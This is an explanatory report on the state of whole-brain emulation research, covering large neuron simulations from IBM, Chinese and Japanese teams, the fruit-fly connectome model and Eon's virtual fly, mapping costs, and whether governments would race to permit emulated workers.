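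IBM got $4.9 million for the first stage, and HRL Laboratories and Hewlett-Packard also won contracts. IBM received another $16.1 million for the next stage, according to BioSpace's *IBM Corporation Moves Closer to Creating Computer Based on Insights*. Its engineers used C2 to test designs before anyone manufactured them. Modha described the cat-scale model as equivalent to a thousand chips with a million neurons each, and IBM delivered one such chip in 2014. Modha (2014) reported in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* that it ran on 70 milliwatts. The chip did not bring anyone closer to having a brain scan to run on it.

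The computer also made the project seem more military, because it was at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory best known for designing nuclear weapons. IEET's *IBM Moves Closer to Creating Computer Based on Insights from the Brain* half-jokingly raises the question of whether to be glad that the laboratory was moving away from weapons or worried that it would make AI into one. But the simulation ran on Dawn because the computer was new, and a program that used every processor and all the memory was a good way to find faults in it, as Vu (2009) explains in *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*.

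### A ladder of species

The cat simulation was the latest in a series, and the series mattered more to arguments about a race than any one animal. IBM began in 2006 by simulating about 40 per cent of a mouse's cortex as a network with artificial wiring, described in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (Modha, 2007). It then simulated a rat's cortex, one per cent of a human's and then a cat's. Modha expected a monkey's to come next, followed by a human's. The table shows how the simulations grew.

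| Scale IBM gave | Date | Neurons | Synapses | Memory of the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of a mouse | December 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 1 terabyte |
| Rat | April 2007 | 56 million | 448 billion | 8 terabytes |
| 1% of a human | March 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 32 terabytes |
| Cat | November 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 144 terabytes |

The last two columns rise almost in proportion. Every run had between 50 and 63 billion synapses per terabyte of memory, so IBM could move to the scale of a larger brain whenever it got access to a bigger computer. The good weak-scaling result suggested that this could continue. However, the slowdown factor rose from about 9 per hertz in the rat-scale run to 643 in the cat-scale run, partly because the later model used a shorter clock tick and more detailed synapses.

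Modha and his colleagues extended the trend in supercomputers and predicted that a human-scale simulation in near real time might be possible in 2019. It would need four petabytes of memory, about 28 times what Dawn had, and a speed of an exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second), about 2,000 times Dawn's. Adee reported that IBM expected it to need its own nuclear power plant. According to the paper's summary, quoted in CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain*, real-time human-scale simulations "appear inevitable" if supercomputers continue to improve. Simulators kept growing, from the Compass program that Modha (2012) announced to *CerebroSim* (2026), which works at the scale of 100 trillion synapses.

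But how much computing "human scale" requires depends on the model as well as on the brain. In 2007 Modha had estimated 37 petaflops (0.037 exaflops) for a human-scale version of his rat model, which was less detailed and ran about nine times slower than real time. The New Atlantis argued that IBM could have simplified its neurons further, used the saved memory to simulate more of them, and announced an "ape-scale" or "human-scale" model on the same computer. The magazine thought those labels would be just as meaningless as "cat-scale".

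This is too harsh, since engineers can use the number of synapses to work out how much memory and communication a brain-sized network needs. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who advocates emulation, considered the run a good measure of progress because it stored some information for every synapse. Hanson quotes him in *Bad Emulation Advance*, a post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. One commenter there compared Modha's work to climate modelling and Markram's to local weather forecasting, and argued that emulation would need both, if only to find out which simplifications are safe.

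The IBM result therefore supports one part of the claim's first condition, that human emulation works, by making it more likely that computers will be able to run a network as large as a human brain. It has no bearing on whether anyone can scan a human brain and turn the scan into a working model, and a bigger computer wouldn't solve the scanning problem. The ladder is misleading here because IBM needed only more memory to move from a cat to a human, whereas emulating a human brain would mean slicing and tracing a much larger brain than a cat's, and no one has yet managed the cat's.

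The simulation offers little support for the second condition, that emulation pays. Dawn used 1.4 megawatts and ran the model 643 times slower than real time, so one hour of simulated activity would have taken about 900 megawatt-hours, which would cost $90,000 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The model could not do any job, so nobody in 2009 could have expected to profit from running it. Computers have become far more efficient since then, so the $90,000 figure is a poor guide to what an emulated worker would cost.

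The simulation has no bearing on the other four conditions, which concern permission, the advantage it brings and the response of other governments. IBM needed no special permission to simulate neurons, and no foreign government had to lift a ban to do the same. There was some international competition in research. Adee mentioned Blue Brain in Switzerland, a European Union project to build an artificial mouse brain for $9.3 million, and a Chinese government project spending $1.5 million on robots with evolving circuits. These are small sums for a race between great powers. The projects show that governments will fund brain-inspired computing when others are doing so, which is much easier than legalising something their voters object to.

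Hanson thought the announcement was big news and bad news. He wanted computing power to be the last of the three technologies to arrive, for much the same reasons he later gave in *The Age of Em*. If models of brain cells came last instead, a sudden insight could give one team a large economic and military lead. Because DARPA was paying for better hardware, he complained that it was "funding exactly the wrong research". He may have overestimated what the chips would do for emulation, because they are built around very simple neurons and would be of little use if a working emulation needs more detail. But if he is right about the order, every further advance by IBM would leave other governments less time to respond once somebody worked out how to copy a brain.

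## Simulations at monkey and human scale

Modha had expected a monkey-scale simulation to follow the cat-scale one, and then a human-scale one. IBM reached both sizes within months of each other in 2012, by making the simulated synapses much simpler than in the cat-scale model.

### More neurons, simpler parts

In *Compass*, Preissl, Wong and colleagues (2012) used a new program of the same name to simulate and test TrueNorth, the chip design IBM was developing for DARPA's SyNAPSE programme. Each TrueNorth core has 256 neurons, and its synapses are a grid of switches that are either on or off. A switch takes a thirty-second of the storage that a synapse took in C2. A computer with 256 terabytes of memory could therefore hold 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, though the simulation ran 388 times slower than real time. The network had three times as many neurons as the human cortex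 but about as many synapses as a monkey's, because IBM allowed 256 synapses per neuron and a neuron in a real brain has about 10,000.

IBM then moved Compass to Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore with 1.5 petabytes of memory. In *10¹⁴*, Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) report a run with 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, 1,542 times slower than real time. Simulating half a second of activity took about 13 minutes. The title is the number of synapses DARPA wanted, 100 trillion, which lies between two textbook estimates for the human brain. Wong and colleagues state that they had not built a realistic simulation of a human brain. The New Atlantis had complained in 2009 that IBM could reach "human-scale" just by simplifying its neurons. IBM did roughly that, though it also had a much bigger computer.

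IBM used CoCoMac, a database of studies in which anatomists traced nerve fibres through macaque brains, to decide which of 77 brain regions to connect. A brain atlas supplied the size of most regions, and the researchers used a median value for the 13 that had no measurement. They chose the specific connections within and between regions to test the computer, spreading the long-distance ones as widely as possible to put the heaviest load on its internal network. IBM also used Compass to recognise written characters and steer robots, but the macaque network did not reproduce any macaque behaviour.

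In August 2025, Zhejiang University in China announced a neuromorphic computer called Darwin Monkey. Its chips work with spiking neurons directly instead of calculating them on ordinary processors. It has 960 chips, supports more than two billion neurons and typically uses 2,000 watts, according to the university's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025). The two billion figure is the machine's capacity and doesn't describe a model of a monkey's brain. The university says that the machine can simulate the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques "at different neuron scales", but doesn't say where the wiring data came from or how fast the simulations run compared with real brains.

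Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* says the machine has more than 100 billion synapses and is roughly on par with a macaque. But 100 billion synapses is less than 1 per cent of IBM's figure for a monkey's cortex, and falls between the mouse and rat simulations that IBM ran in 2006 and 2007. The machine's low power use is more impressive, at about a seven-hundredth of Dawn's, though per synapse it is only about an eighth of Dawn's.

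### Fewer neurons, more detail

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a mouse's cortex, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. It had only about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, told GeekWire that the model represents each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments. That is close to the detail Markram had accused IBM of leaving out. The model is still simplified. Neulite's *Publication*, a summary by the simulator's developers, describes the neuron model as "perisomatic", meaning that the active ion channels are near the cell body and the branches only conduct passively.

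Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate each second of activity in the mouse model, which used most of the machine. Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, would also fit on Fugaku. That is more than 600 times as many neurons as the mouse model had, so if running time grew in proportion, simulating one second of macaque brain activity would take about six hours.

The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) calls the model a "virtual copy" of a mouse cortex. Its data came from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, which combine measurements from many mice, so it isn't a copy of any one mouse's cortex. The model can't learn, and Arkhipov said it also lacks detailed sensory input and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how groups of neurons respond. He stressed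 that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong.

### Human size

Two Chinese teams have run networks with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports the first, a network at Fudan University in Shanghai with 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran 65 times slower than real time when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. IBM's cat-scale model would have run about 4,500 times slower than real time at the lower rate, so the Fudan network was about 70 times faster, with five times as many synapses.

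The Fudan team inferred the wiring from a magnetic resonance scan of one of its own members. This is the closest any of these networks comes to copying an individual, but it isn't very close. According to Asimov Press, the scan's resolution was a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and the model had about 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times too few.

In September 2026 a team at Sun Yat-sen University doubled the number of simulated synapses to 100 trillion with *CerebroSim*, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The researchers used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each of about 20,000 small blocks of tissue and the strength of the connections between blocks. A table of connections between that many blocks has about 400 million entries, so there was at most one measured number for every 250,000 synapses. The program filled in the rest at random.

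The simulation doesn't store its synapses. When a neuron fires, a random number generator recreates its connections, which are always the same because the generator starts from the same seed each time. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 per cent. The method works only because the connections are random and never change. An emulation would have to store real connections and update them as it learned, and nobody knows what values to store. LineShine probably has enough memory for them, since 100 trillion synapses at the 16 bytes each that IBM used in 2007 would take 1.6 petabytes, and the part of the machine used for the run has more than ten.

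Press reports overstate how close work at Jülich in Germany has come to human scale. Futurism wrote that a team had shown that a network matching the human cortex could run on JUPITER, the supercomputer there. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) actually simulated 230 million randomly connected neurons on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. For larger networks, they had four processors build only their own shares of the network and measured the time and memory this took. They did not simulate activity in these partial networks. The figure of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER is an extrapolation. The same team did simulate 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, each reduced to a patch of one square millimetre, 15 times slower than real time.

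The table sets these networks beside real brains. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown factor | Power | Source of wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | 643 at 1 Hz | 1.4 MW | Cat cortex statistics |
| Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388 at 8 Hz | – | Macaque regions |
| Compass on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 | – | Macaque regions |
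| Fudan, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 at 7 Hz | – | Scan of one person |
| Darwin Monkey, 2025 | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | – | 2 kW | – |
| Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 | – | Mouse databases |
| Leonardo, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | – | – | Random |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 15 | – | Macaque cortex |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | – | – | Human brain scans |
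| *Real cat cortex* | Just under 1 billion | Just over 6 trillion | 1 | – | |
| *Real macaque brain* | 6 billion | About 16 trillion (cortex) | 1 | – | |
| *Real human brain* | 86 billion | 60 to 1,000 trillion | 1 | About 20 W | |

Estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain vary so much that "human scale" is a loose target. CerebroSim has more synapses than the lowest estimate, which is one of two that Wong and colleagues cite, but a tenth of the highest, which comes from *Digital Twin Brain*, an account of the Fudan simulator.

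### Why human size isn't emulation

None of these networks controlled a body or behaved like an animal. Darwin Monkey runs a version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek that can solve mathematical problems, but this model is ordinary AI adapted to unusual chips.

An emulation needs facts about one brain that the human-sized models replace with averages or guesses. It has to copy a particular person's wiring, since memories and skills presumably depend on which neurons connect. It also needs the strength of each synapse, which CerebroSim draws from a bell curve, and the type of each cell. CerebroSim puts a standard circuit of excitatory and inhibitory cells in each block of tissue, although real neurons vary far more than that. Finally, an emulation needs details of the brain's chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopes reveal little about which transmitters a neuron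 releases or which receptors and ion channels it has, and that most models leave out neuromodulation.

Asimov Press estimates that even a fairly simple model of a neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to between 9 trillion and 860 trillion unknown values, and using a supercomputer doesn't reduce that number. Researchers could estimate many of these values from recordings of a living brain, but the best optical methods record about a million cells 20 times a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 860,000 times as much data.

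A human-sized network might not need to copy any person's wiring. With roughly the right statistics, it might learn to do a job, as a newborn baby eventually does. Markus Diesmann of the Jülich team told New Scientist, in remarks that Futurism quotes, that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". The idea is reasonable, but these simulations can't test it because neither CerebroSim nor the Fugaku model can learn. CerebroSim's developers fixed its synapses because they thought there was too little evidence to model learning across the whole brain. If a later version did learn a job, it would be a new kind of AI, not a copy of a person. Hanson's economics might still apply to it, but nobody would have to give up their brain for scanning, and a ban on copying people wouldn't cover it.

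The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that a working copy of a small animal's brain could be only several years away, and that people alive today might see a working copy of a human brain. Simulations therefore reached the number of neurons in a human brain before anyone had reproduced how a small animal's brain works.

### Who paid, and whether they were racing

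Governments paid for much of this work. DARPA funded Compass, and the US nuclear weapons agency gave it time on Sequoia. The Fugaku project had grants from the Japanese government, the US National Institutes of Health and the US National Science Foundation, and some private Japanese money. One of the Japanese grants was for scaling up circuit models "towards building a human digital brain from bottom up". Japan and the United States both funded the Fugaku simulation, which suggests they were not racing each other to that goal.

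The language of national competition is clearest in China. Zhejiang University announced that Darwin Monkey "positions China at the forefront of global neuromorphic computing research". In June 2026 LineShine displaced the American El Capitan at the top of the TOP500 (2026) ranking of supercomputers, which US machines have generally dominated (Scientific American, *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*). Shenzhen Government Online emphasises that LineShine's hardware and software are both Chinese. LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, also co-wrote *CerebroSim*, so the human-scale run helped to show what the new machine could do, much as the cat-scale run had done for Dawn. Sun Yat-sen University's list of uses for LineShine includes weather, materials and drug discovery as well as brain science.

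Researchers sometimes call their work a race. *Constructive community race* (2025) uses the word for a friendly contest in which groups run the same model of a small patch of cortex on different simulators and chips to see which performs best.

Prestige and better chips are enough to explain most of this spending. A government can get both from a randomly wired network, so it would have reason to fund one even if emulated workers were impossible. The announced aims are to study epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease, test drugs and build more efficient AI hardware. They don't include replacing workers with copies of people. The growth in the size of simulations is therefore poor evidence that governments feel the economic pressure Hanson and Shulman describe. Prestige could still matter later, because a government that wanted to be first might pay for one famous emulation while forbidding anyone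 to employ it. That would be a much smaller step than the claim predicts.

No government had to change a law for any of this work, or for the cat-scale run. The closest thing to a legal obstacle was that CINECA, the Italian computing centre that operates Leonardo, limited the size of jobs, which kept Golosio and colleagues from using more of the machine.

LineShine bears on the claim's fifth condition, that other countries cannot stop the permitting country. China has now run a human-scale network on processors it designed itself, so a chip embargo would have less effect on China than on a small country that imports its chips. But one supercomputer is far less than the industry needed to run millions of emulated workers.

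The simulations also suggest that computers will not be the last of Hanson's three technologies to arrive. Modha said in 2009 that a human-scale simulation in near real time would need an exaflop and four petabytes of memory, and LineShine has more than twice as much of each. LineShine may not run such a simulation in near real time, because CerebroSim used only about 1 per cent of the processors' peak performance and these programs spend much of their time moving data. But computers are far ahead of scanning and of models of brain cells, which is the order Hanson feared.

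## The emulated fruit fly and the animals that come next

The human-sized networks were not built from any individual's wiring. The fruit fly's brain is the largest for which scientists have both a complete wiring diagram and a working model built from it. In March 2026, a San Francisco company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. If emulation moves from small animals to larger ones, governments might see human emulation coming years ahead and have time to agree on a response.

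### A fly's brain as a program

The wiring comes from FlyWire, a consortium that published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain in October 2024. The connectome has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned this wiring into a program with 127,400 neurons. That is 91 per cent of FlyWire's final count, just over the 90 per cent that Zanichelli and colleagues require to call a model "whole brain".

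Every cell in the program is the same kind of spiking neuron model. It rests at −52 millivolts. When a neighbour fires, the pulse pushes the voltage up or down, and the voltage then leaks back towards its resting level. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. In symbols,

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ,

where v is the voltage, V the resting voltage and g the input remaining from recent pulses. T, 20 milliseconds, sets how fast the voltage leaks, and τ, 5 milliseconds, sets how fast a pulse's effect fades. Each pulse adds 0.275 millivolts to g for every excitatory synapse between the two cells and subtracts as much for every inhibitory one. On these figures, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier research and adjusted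 only the 0.275.

The wiring diagram alone doesn't show which synapses excite and which inhibit. That depends on the transmitter each neuron releases, which software predicts from the microscope images. No neuron in the model fires until the experimenter activates some of them, although many real neurons fire on their own.

### Tests against living flies

The main test was a feeding reflex. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether MN9 fired. It fired in all 100 runs with the fly's real connection strengths, but in only one run out of 100 after they shuffled the strengths at random. The same shuffle would make little difference to a network like CerebroSim, whose individual connections were already random.

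The researchers then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types. This is probably where Eon Systems, the company behind the upload, got the "95% accuracy" in its announcement, which Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* appears to reprint. But most of the types don't move the proboscis, so guessing "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model's identification of 10 of the 14 types that do move it is more informative.

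Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. Without the proboscis screen, the figure was 84 per cent. Some predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one class of taste neuron attracts flies to weak salt, but the model correctly predicted that it suppresses feeding. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, one group of touch neurons connects to a cell through 103 synapses and another connects to the same cell through 78. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly excite the cell.

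The model did worst with inhibitory neurons, because inhibiting a cell that is already silent has no effect. It also failed on a cell that probably works through neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

### Eon's virtual fly

Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, is now head of engineering at Eon. The company's video shows a virtual fly following taste cues towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, walking on and eating. Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), credits it with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. The 2024 model, which had no body, got the same score for how often it was right about the neurons behind two reflexes. That score is weak evidence of how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one, and Eon's technical account gives no measurement of this.

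The technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much weaker claims than the announcement. Eon joined the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. A program then reads a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "go forward". The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. Eon also attached a model of the fly's visual system, but calls its activity "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour.

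Much of the fly's behavior came from its body's controllers, which had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each descending neuron influenced them. A real fly turns signals from these neurons into steps with about 15,000 neurons in its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, and Eon simulated none of those. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, argues that a short script could have produced much the same video by making the fly groom when dusty, eat when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk.

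Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington posted a draft paper about a project it had begun in December. The group had connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination by trial and error until it walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who was not involved, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might produce a walking fly in this way. The objection is convincing for walking but weaker for feeding, because Eon's fly eats when MN9 fires, and in the 2024 test a shuffled brain almost never made MN9 fire. The connectome therefore probably determines when the fly eats, even though other software moves its legs. Eon could check this by repeating the demonstration with a shuffled brain.

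The virtual fly cannot learn, because the strengths of its synapses never change. It also has no hunger or arousal, so it can't respond to sugar differently after a meal. The inability to learn matters more for the economic argument, because an emulated clerk who forgot every instruction would be worth very little.

Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly". According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, had urged the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence, and Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment.

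Newer maps could supply some of the missing parts. In September 2026, Google, the Janelia research campus and other partners published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). With the nerve cord included, modellers could follow a command from the brain towards the muscles instead of handing it to a ready-made controller. A separate map of a fly's nervous system, published in June, suggests that they will need to, because it shows that local circuits share control of behaviour with the brain (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*).

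### Forty years with a map of the worm

Biologists have had the connectome of *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody can yet simulate everything the worm does. A lack of computing power isn't the reason, since according to Asimov Press a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has.

The map leaves out much of what determines the worm's behaviour. Most of the worm's neurons probably send graded signals instead of pulses, so a spiking model doesn't suit them. They also communicate through neuropeptides, which can reach cells that share no synapse with the sender. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections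 can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

Measuring the missing values is hard in such a small animal. To record a cell's electrical properties directly, a researcher has to cut through the worm's outer layer and hold the worm still. Microscopes can follow about half the neurons in an immobilised worm, but less than a third in one that is free to crawl. The best recent model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 neurons in detail and crawls in a realistic zigzag. Its developers had electrical recordings for only five representative neurons and inferred the values for the rest.

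The fly model did better partly because its makers tested it on two short reflexes whose inputs and outputs biologists already knew well. It would probably have the same problems as the worm models if it were tested on behaviour that depends on memory or mood.

### From fish to people

The next animal is likely to be the larval zebrafish. It has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent body, so microscopes can record the activity of most of its brain while it is alive. Google and its academic partners have released a preliminary dataset with the activity and wiring of a single fish. Zanichelli and colleagues want to use such data to learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then apply what they learn to larger brains.

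The plan depends on those rules because nobody expects to record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron soon. Even a mouse brain would require about 700 times the data rate of today's best optical recordings. Researchers would instead have to infer how each neuron behaves from a scan of a dead brain, an approach that Asimov Press calls speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

The table gives cost and time estimates from the Asimov Press essay by Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report. The estimates assume that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading, which means checking traced neurons for errors. A dash means neither the essay nor the report gives a figure.

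| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far | Cost of a full map | First convincing emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | A few hundred thousand dollars for another | In 3 to 8 years, for about $100 million |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Imaged, not fully proofread | – | As for the fly |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% | Low hundreds of millions | 2030s, about $1 billion |
| Macaque | 6 billion | – | – | – |
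| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% | About $100 billion | Late 2040s, tens of billions |

Schons considers these estimates optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. The two cost estimates for the human brain also conflict, since the map alone would cost more than the whole emulation. The $100 billion estimate for the map is based on today's prices for microscopes and storage, so the lower estimate for the emulation makes sense only if those prices fall a long way first.

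Proofreading has so far accounted for most of the cost. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check a fly neuron and 40 hours or more to check a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. At 40 hours each, the neurons of one mouse would take 1.4 million years of full-time work. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and imaging it $200 million to $300 million. Google's PATHFINDER software has since cut the human work about eightyfold. A mouse would still take about 17,500 years, so the estimates in the table depend on further progress. A method from the nonprofit E11 Bio might help by labelling each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that software can tell neighbouring cells apart.

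The amount of image data is a further obstacle to emulating human brains. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and images of a human brain would fill 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. The best compression reported so far, a factor of 128, would reduce the data for a human brain to about 16 to 22 exabytes.

Eon's target is to emulate a mouse within two years, according to TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*. That is very hard to believe, because a US government programme to map the mouse brain aims to scan only a thirtieth of it by 2028.

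Schons also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not be a copy of any one person. It might have to learn a job from scratch. Hanson's emulated lawyer, who arrives already trained and can start work the same day, would require a further advance.

### Stanford's predictive model

In November 2026, Stanford University launched a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, which sounds like a shortcut to emulating one. Its scientists plan to train the twin on about 14,000 hours of recordings, collected over five years from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, do memory tasks and describe what they experienced. One type of scanner will locate brain activity to within about a millimetre,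 and another will time it to within about a millisecond.

The project will produce an artificial neural network that predicts brain activity. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) says the team will test it on data held back from training, which is a sound way to check predictions. But the team will not trace a connectome. The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 identified cells, and a scan with cubic-millimetre resolution blends the activity of all of them. The team proposes that a model trained on both types of recording could recover much finer detail, matching that from electrodes inside the brain. Even if it does, the model would simulate brain activity in general, without any one person's memories or skills.

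Work on the worm also suggests that this approach needs a lot of data. One team trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting 180 steps ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### Would governments see it coming?

On Schons's estimates, governments would get plenty of warning. Budgets would have to rise from $100 million for a fly or fish to tens of billions for a human, and the work would be hard to hide. The Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse needed 20 electron microscopes running for five years. At the same speed, scanning a human brain, which has 1,200 times as many neurons, in five years would take something like 24,000 microscopes. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so a government could follow most of the field by reading their papers.

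This would help most in Hanson's fast scenario, in which other governments would have only months to respond once a permitting country's economy took off. A convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s would give them years more to prepare, but it might also prompt ambitious governments to invest in emulation.

False alarms could make officials less likely to heed a real warning. Those who read in 2026 that a fly had been uploaded, and then learned that it could not remember anything, may pay less attention to an announcement about a mouse. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, calls for agreed success criteria in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Governments need such criteria as much as scientists do. One useful criterion would be whether an emulated mouse can learn a new maze about as fast as a living mouse and still remember it the next day.

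The last step might still be the surprise that Hanson feared. The worm's map is 40 years old and still lacks a good enough model, and a scan of a human brain could likewise sit unused until modelling improved. That advance might come from work on fish, cost little and spread as a file, so a government that watched only for large scanning projects would miss it.

### Monkeys as a checkpoint

Monkeys would be a natural stage between mice and people, and many countries already regulate research on them. European Union law allows experiments on live monkeys only for certain purposes, including basic research and the study of serious human disease, and only when no other species would do. In the United States, a committee at each institution must approve such work. Neither system covers flies or roundworms, so Eon and its predecessors didn't need this approval.

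These rules are a weak check on emulation. They exist to protect animals, so a project that promised to help Alzheimer's patients could satisfy them whatever else its results made possible. The European directive does not count killing an animal solely for its tissue as an experiment, so it restricts recording from live monkeys far more than scanning dead ones. Developers might also skip monkeys and go straight from mice to humans, as Schons's timetable does. The 2025 report doesn't cover macaques either.

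Scientists can also move to another country. In 2020 Nikos Logothetis, a leading neuroscientist in Germany, announced that he would take his primate research to Shanghai after years of conflict with animal-rights campaigners. This was jurisdiction shopping in a field that emulation would depend on, but Germany did not relax its rules to keep him. Published brain maps cross borders even more easily. Software engineers "immediately" had the male fly's map playing the video game Doom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

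Research on people has its own controls. Chan (2026) reports in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that Stanford's team cannot recruit volunteers until an ethics board approves. But US federal rules direct these boards to weigh the risks to participants, not the long-range effects of applying the knowledge. A board therefore could not reject a safe recording method on the grounds that it might lead to emulated workers. The same rules define a human subject as a living person. A scan for emulation would begin after death, so the main legal limits on it in the United States would be the laws on donating bodies and tissue.

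## What an emulated worker would cost beside ordinary AI

Even if someone donates a brain and the scan and the model both work, an employer would still have to rent computers to run the emulation, and could spend the same money on people or ordinary AI. Emulated workers would have to cost less than both for the same work before economic pressure could push other countries to permit them.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an April 2026 analysis, is the most detailed attempt to price an emulated worker. It estimates the running cost at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, as part of a study of whether emulations could help make advanced AI safe. The author used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for the estimates and the writing, and Claude wrote most of the appendices. The appendices show each step of the detailed calculations, so a reader can check the arithmetic,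 which is mostly correct.

### How many chips a brain needs

The estimate starts from a model in Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 report, with 86 billion neurons of five compartments each and 170 trillion synapses. Updating all of them 10,000 times a second takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second, 98 per cent of them for synapses. The analysis measures computing power in H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. Much of an H100's speed comes from circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers, which are no use for a network as sparse as a brain. Without those circuits, the chip does 67 trillion calculations a second, so the model would need about 209,000 chips. It would need even more to move the data. Fetching the state of every synapse 10,000 times a second would take nine million chips, or 900,000 if clever programming cut the traffic tenfold.

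Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nothing happens in at least 99.9 per cent of the synapse updates. A program can skip those, as IBM's C2 did. According to the analysis, this should make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster. Storing numbers less precisely doubles the speed again, and about 5,000 chips could then do the calculations in real time.

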